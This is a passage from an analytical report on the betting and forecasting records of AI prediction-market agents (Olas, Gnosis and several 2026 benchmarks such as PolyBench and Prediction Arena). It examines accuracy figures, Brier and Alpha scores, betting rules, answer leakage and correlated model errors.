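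Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026) reported an average accuracy of 68% over the 30 days to 14 June 2026, with about 375 agents active per day. This is stronger evidence than Gnosis's 65%, because it covers all the agents' predictions instead of only those of the top performers. But the agents buy forecasts from the same suppliers and bet on many of the same questions. If Omen opened about ten markets a day, the rate in Gnosis's hackathon guide, the month covered only about 300 questions. The standard error would then be about 2.7 points, however many predictions the agents made. Like Gnosis, Olas gave neither the average price nor the share of questions that resolved No.

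Olas's other accuracy figures are higher than the 68% average. Olas (2024) advertised 79% in a case study about its work with Gnosis, but didn't say what period this covered. Olas (2025) reported accuracy of up to about 74% for "selected" agents and an 85% month-to-date return for one of them. With hundreds of agents running, a few will have an excellent month by chance, so the average is the better guide to how accurate the agents are.

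Profit is harder to interpret because Olas also pays people to run agents. An owner can stake (lock up) OLAS, the project's token, and earn more of it while the agent stays active. The owner can therefore come out ahead even if the agent loses money on its bets, and so has a reason to keep it trading. Olas's Predict page shows the agents' average total return beside the yearly rate from staking. If that total includes staking rewards, it doesn't measure how well the agents bet. Transaction counts don't measure this either, since Omenstrat's 521,000 transactions in that 30-day period include payments to Mechs and the collection of winnings.

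Polystrat trades on Polymarket, which uses an order book and has no partner-funded pool like Omen's for agents to profit from. Olas launched it in February 2026 and also offered users activity rewards, according to *Introducing Polystrat, an AI Agent That Trades Polymarket on Autopilot* (2026). About a month later, Olas co-founder David Minarsch told CoinDesk that over 37% of Polystrat agents were in profit, and he put the share for human traders at less than half of that (*AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, 2026). CoinDesk cited third-party estimates of 7% to 13% for humans and didn't state whether the agents' profits included rewards.

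Up to 63% of the agents were not in profit. The comparison with humans is weak because the agents had traded for only about a month. A trader who repeatedly pays 0.51 for a token with an even chance of winning loses 2% on average, but still has a 38% chance of being ahead after 100 equal bets and a 25% chance after 1,000. A group of new traders with no skill could therefore easily have 37% of its members in profit, and do better on this measure than people who have traded for years.

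The other early numbers add little information. The best single trade returned 376%, as would any winning token bought at 0.21. Olas (2026) counted nearly 14,700 trades by early April, but they were spread across only 1,750 markets. That is an average of about eight trades per market, and trades in the same market may have won or lost together.

Accrue's tracker page *olas-atatakai* shows that a small Polymarket account had a 66.3% win rate over 107 trades but lost 6 dollars, or 3.1%. The account's name suggests that it belongs to an Olas agent but doesn't prove it. If the account staked the same amount on every trade and held each position until the market resolved, it paid about 0.68 dollars per token, slightly more than the 0.66 dollars at which it would have broken even.

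## What controlled tests of forecasting and trading agents show

An agent's live results depend on its forecasts, its stakes, the prices it finds and luck. A controlled test fixes some of these so that researchers can measure the others.

### The library's Benchmarker

The library includes a class called Benchmarker for testing agents. A developer gives it a list of markets and a list of agents, and it collects a forecast from every agent on every question without placing bets. It reports measures including the squared error of the probabilities, the share of correct outcomes, and the average cost and time per forecast, according to Prediction Market Agent Tooling's guide, *Benchmarker*. Gnosis describes the test as a comparison with the "wisdom of the crowd".

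The squared error in Prediction Market Agent Tooling's *Benchmark Module* compares the agent's probability with the market's, whereas a Brier score compares it with the outcome. On an open market, this measures agreement with the crowd. An agent that copied the price would get a perfect score of zero but could never make money. If an agent knew something the crowd didn't, it would score badly until the price moved toward its estimate.

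An early, undated report that evangriffiths posted on GitHub compared two agents, evo and olas, on 24 Manifold questions. Manifold's price for Donald Trump winning the 2024 election was 0.43, while evo gave 0.55 and olas gave 0.75. Evo looked better when measured against the price, with a squared error of 0.02 to olas's 0.10. But Trump won, so olas had the better Brier score on that question, 0.06 to evo's 0.20.

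Neither agent was reliable. In the same report, evo gave Joe Biden an 80% chance of winning that election and olas gave him 85%, so each agent's probabilities for the two candidates totaled well over 100%. The Benchmarker doesn't detect this because it scores each question separately. It is still an easy way to find bad agents, since a forecast far from a well-traded price is usually wrong.

### How past questions leak their answers

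A developer can instead test agents on questions that have already resolved, but the agents may then have access to the answers. A language model trained after the event may have learned the outcome in training, and a web search may return an article that reports it.

For a resolved market, the Benchmarker gives the agent the market's creation date and an instruction to use only data from before then. It doesn't enforce the instruction, so the agent's developer has to. The developer can filter search results by date but can't remove facts from a trained model. Date filters are also imperfect, because publishers update old pages and search engines favour pages that later events made important. In *Foresight-32B Beats Frontier LLMs on Live Polymarket Predictions*, Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, acknowledged a constant risk of "subtle leakage" in its earlier tests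 on past questions and said it had switched to open ones.

Open questions avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. Prophet Arena, a benchmark described in the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, uses only unresolved events for this reason. The drawback is that researchers must wait for the events to resolve before they have results. Leakage also makes it hard to find out how a newer model would have done on the questions Gnosis's agents faced in 2024.

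### Replays of recorded markets

In a replay, an agent trades against a recording of a real market. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) uses recordings of four events from January 2026 on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange: a Bitcoin price, a New York temperature and two American football outcomes. Each agent started each event with $1,000 and could trade every five minutes. The simulator charged fees and held unfilled orders in a queue.

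An agent using GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, bought 2,077 contracts and lost $110.62, or 2.77% of its money. An agent that traded at random bought 83 contracts and lost $5.13, or 0.13%. The gap in total losses comes from the difference in trading volume, since the language model lost about 5 cents per contract and the random agent about 6 cents. The language model received prices, its cash and its positions but no news, so it had little chance of estimating probabilities better than the market.

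The third agent followed a simple rule with no language model, buying when a price fell unusually far below its recent average and selling when it rose unusually far above. It gained $66.68, or 1.67%, but $64.10 of that came from the Bitcoin event. The test shows that heavy trading without information is expensive, but four events are too few to show that the rule works.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated betting from forecasting in *Beyond Forecasting* by replaying the saved forecasts of their agent, Raven. Raven had traded on Polymarket and saved its probability and the market price for each decision. The researchers applied five betting rules to these same forecasts, so any difference in return comes from which forecasts a rule bets on and how much it stakes.

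| Betting rule | Bets | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast above the price | 58 | −10.7% |
| The same bets, with stakes proportional to the gap between forecast and price | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 where the gap is more than five percentage points | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on bets that pass Raven's checks | 42 | −4.7% |
| Bets that pass the checks, at a quarter of the Kelly stake | 42 | +15.9% |

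Raven's checks reject bets when the market data is old, the agent's confidence or market liquidity is low, or too much money already depends on one event. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329 overall, and those that passed the checks scored 0.258. Both are worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always answering 0.5. The 55.5% loss suggests that the agent was most wrong where it disagreed most with the market.

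Staking a fraction of the Kelly amount protects an agent that overestimates its edge. Suppose a token costs 0.50, the agent believes the probability is 0.70, and the true probability is 0.60. The full Kelly stake is 40% of the agent's money, which would shrink its wealth by about 0.2% per bet in the long run. A quarter of that stake would grow its wealth by about 1.5% per bet.

Dividing every stake by four leaves the percentage return unchanged, so it doesn't explain the jump from −4.7% to +15.9%. The jump came from varying the stakes from bet to bet, which had been disastrous without the checks. Resampling the 42 bets gave a 95% interval of 3.8% to 30.0% for the return. The researchers then added 90 bets from an earlier account and staked $10 on each of the 132. The return was 5.9%, with an interval of −4.5% to 16.1%, so it could have been luck. They couldn't test the Kelly stakes on this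 larger set because the earlier account was about 100 times bigger.

The profitable rule's return comes from 42 bets, some of which hadn't resolved and were valued at market prices. Even so, the wide range of returns is a reason for caution about Gnosis's profit figures, since the same forecasts could have made or lost money depending on the betting rule.

### Recent models on Polymarket and Kalshi

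*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) tested seven language models on Polymarket questions from 6 to 12 February 2026. For each market, the models received the rules, the order book and, in most cases, recent news, and could then bet or skip. The researchers simulated purchases of up to $10 from the recorded order books and used about 5,100 markets that had resolved by 21 February.

| Model | Share of bets that were right | Return on money staked |
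|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% |
| Trinity-Large | 42.7% | −9.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% |

Gemini was right more often than MiMo but earned less, and Trinity lost less than Grok despite being wrong on most of its bets. Gemini's and MiMo's gains may be luck. A few long shots that returned over 1,000% lifted the results, and MiMo's average return per trade was 0.02 standard deviations above zero, with Gemini's half as large. Over 5,000 independent trades, MiMo's average is about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The losses of Grok, GPT-OSS and MiniMax are harder to attribute to chance. Their averages were 0.17 to 0.22 standard deviations below zero, which would be strong evidence of a real loss even over 500 independent trades.

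Larger stakes reduced the gains of both profitable models because the simulated buyer ran out of cheap offers. Model costs were hardly an obstacle, since the most expensive model cost $11.50 for all 5,097 markets, or about a fifth of a cent each. Cheng and colleagues didn't calculate Brier scores, arguing that volatile markets provide no reliable reference probability. But a Brier score needs only the forecast and the outcome, so they could have used it to measure forecasting separately from betting.

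In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of six models $10,000 in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, with web search and a notebook. All the models chose from the same 29 series of markets. From 9 February, they also traded on Polymarket, where they could search for any market.

| Model | Kalshi return | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades | Settled Polymarket bets won |
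|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.09% | 95 | 10.5% |
| Grok 4.20 (checkpoint) | −20.0% | −1.85% | 18 | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.42% | 127 | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.68% | 86 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.81% | 155 | 14.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0.00% | 0 | None settled |

The much better results on Polymarket don't show that the models chose better bets there, because returns are percentages of the starting balance, not of the money staked. Grok 4.1 Fast broke even because it never traded, and the others may also have kept most of their money in cash. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket but still lost more than GLM-4.7, which won 10.5%.

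Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in three days of trading with simulated money. The models' returns ranged from −10.06% to +6.02%, but three days is too short to tell skill from luck. The agents submitted trades rather than probabilities, so this test has no Brier scores either.

Most of the models in these two tests came out more than a year after the August 2024 version of GPT-4o that Gnosis's agent used to make its $834.73 profit. The newer models traded on order books, while Gnosis's agent could win money from Omen's funded pools, so their losses don't mean that newer models forecast worse. The losses also don't show what a current model could earn, because the tests ended in March 2026 and developers have released much stronger models since.

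### Forecasts scored against the price

*Foresight Arena* tests forecasting without betting. In each round, agents give probabilities for about seven Polymarket questions. Before the deadline, each agent combines its forecasts with a secret number and publishes a hash of the result, a short code that doesn't reveal the forecasts. After the deadline, the agent reveals the forecasts and the secret number, and a contract checks that they match the hash. This commit-reveal design stops agents from copying each other or changing their forecasts later. The contract reads the outcomes from Gnosis's Conditional Token Framework.

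The design doesn't prevent selective advertising. Anyone can register an agent, so a developer could enter 20 and promote only the best.

The main measure is the Alpha Score, which is the market's Brier score minus the agent's. If the price is b, the agent's forecast is p, and the outcome x is 1 for Yes and 0 for No, the score for one question is

(b − x)² − (p − x)².

For example, if the price is 0.60, the agent's estimate is 0.80 and the answer is Yes, the score is 0.16 − 0.04, or +0.12. If the answer is No, the score is 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28. An agent that copies the price always scores zero. That is the best possible result on the Benchmarker's squared error, but it shows no skill on this score.

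An agent can have an Alpha Score of zero and still find profitable bets. In the earlier example, the price is 0.50, the forecast is 0.70 and the true probability is 0.60. The forecast and the price are equally far from the true probability, so the expected Alpha Score is zero. But a token that costs 0.50 is worth 0.60 on average, so buying it returns an average of 20% before costs. The agent correctly sees that the price is too low but overestimates by how much, so the size of its stake matters a lot.

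Trading costs can erase such a gain. According to Wang and colleagues, Prophet Arena's results show that leading models estimate probabilities as well as the market does but lose money when they bet. Besides costs, this could happen if the models mostly repeat the market's price or size their bets badly.

Measuring an Alpha Score takes a lot of data because the scores are small. An agent whose probabilities are exactly right and differ from the market price by 0.15 has an expected score of 0.0225. If the questions are independent, detecting a true score of 0.02 with 80% probability takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and detecting 0.01 takes about 1,400. At about ten new Omen markets a day, 350 forecasts would take about five weeks. Gnosis could calculate Alpha Scores for its own agents, which already store their probabilities on Gnosis Chain.

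According to the results section of *Foresight Arena*, a simulation generated every number in the paper's leaderboard, and the model names, such as claude-opus-4-5 and gpt-5-2, are placeholders. The leaderboard is therefore no evidence about any real agent, although the paper's introduction calls the results live.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

Prediction markets work best when traders make different mistakes, because the errors then partly cancel out. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), Begin, Gho and colleagues tested whether this happens when the traders are language models. In their main experiment, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, traded on which of two answers to a factual question was true. The correlation between two agents' errors averaged 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

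With N agents and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters who would be equally informative is roughly

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. Adding more agents barely helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation, and 1/ρ is also about 1.4. In the experiment, markets with 5 to 40 agents were between 66% and 70% accurate, about the same as one agent alone. Across different model families, the average correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

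The researchers traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training step that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. In one 8-billion-parameter model, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

These figures may not carry over to forecasting. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The agents did no research and answered no questions about future events. People's errors would also be correlated, because some questions are hard for everyone, and the experiment had no human group for comparison.

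Even so, the result weakens Gnosis's argument that more AI agents will make markets more accurate. Olas's hundreds of agents on Omen buy forecasts from the same suppliers, and many of Gnosis's agents share the Prophet research method. If their errors had a correlation of 0.70, 375 agents would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the market could give a high probability to the wrong outcome despite heavy trading. A trader with a different model or better information could profit from the mistake. Correlated errors would also make Omen's price a poor benchmark, since an agent's forecast could match it simply because similar agents had set it.

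### Comparison with the live betting record

An agent can win most of its bets and still lose money. This happened to Grok 4.1 Fast in PolyBench, a controlled test, and to the small Polymarket account in live betting. Larger stakes reduce returns on an order book, as they do in Omen's pools.

Researchers need a controlled test to compare several betting rules on the same forecasts, or several models on the same questions at the same prices. If the test records probabilities, they can also measure forecasting skill separately from the effects of stakes and fees.

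Live betting tests whether an agent can make its trades. In Prediction Arena, the exchange often rejected real orders because nobody would trade at the requested price, but the simulated accounts filled every order. A replay has a similar weakness, because the recorded traders can't react to the agent. Live trading also exposes an agent to invalid questions, failed transactions and competitors that copy a profitable strategy.

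None of these trading tests included an agent built with Gnosis's library, so they can't explain its agents' live profits.
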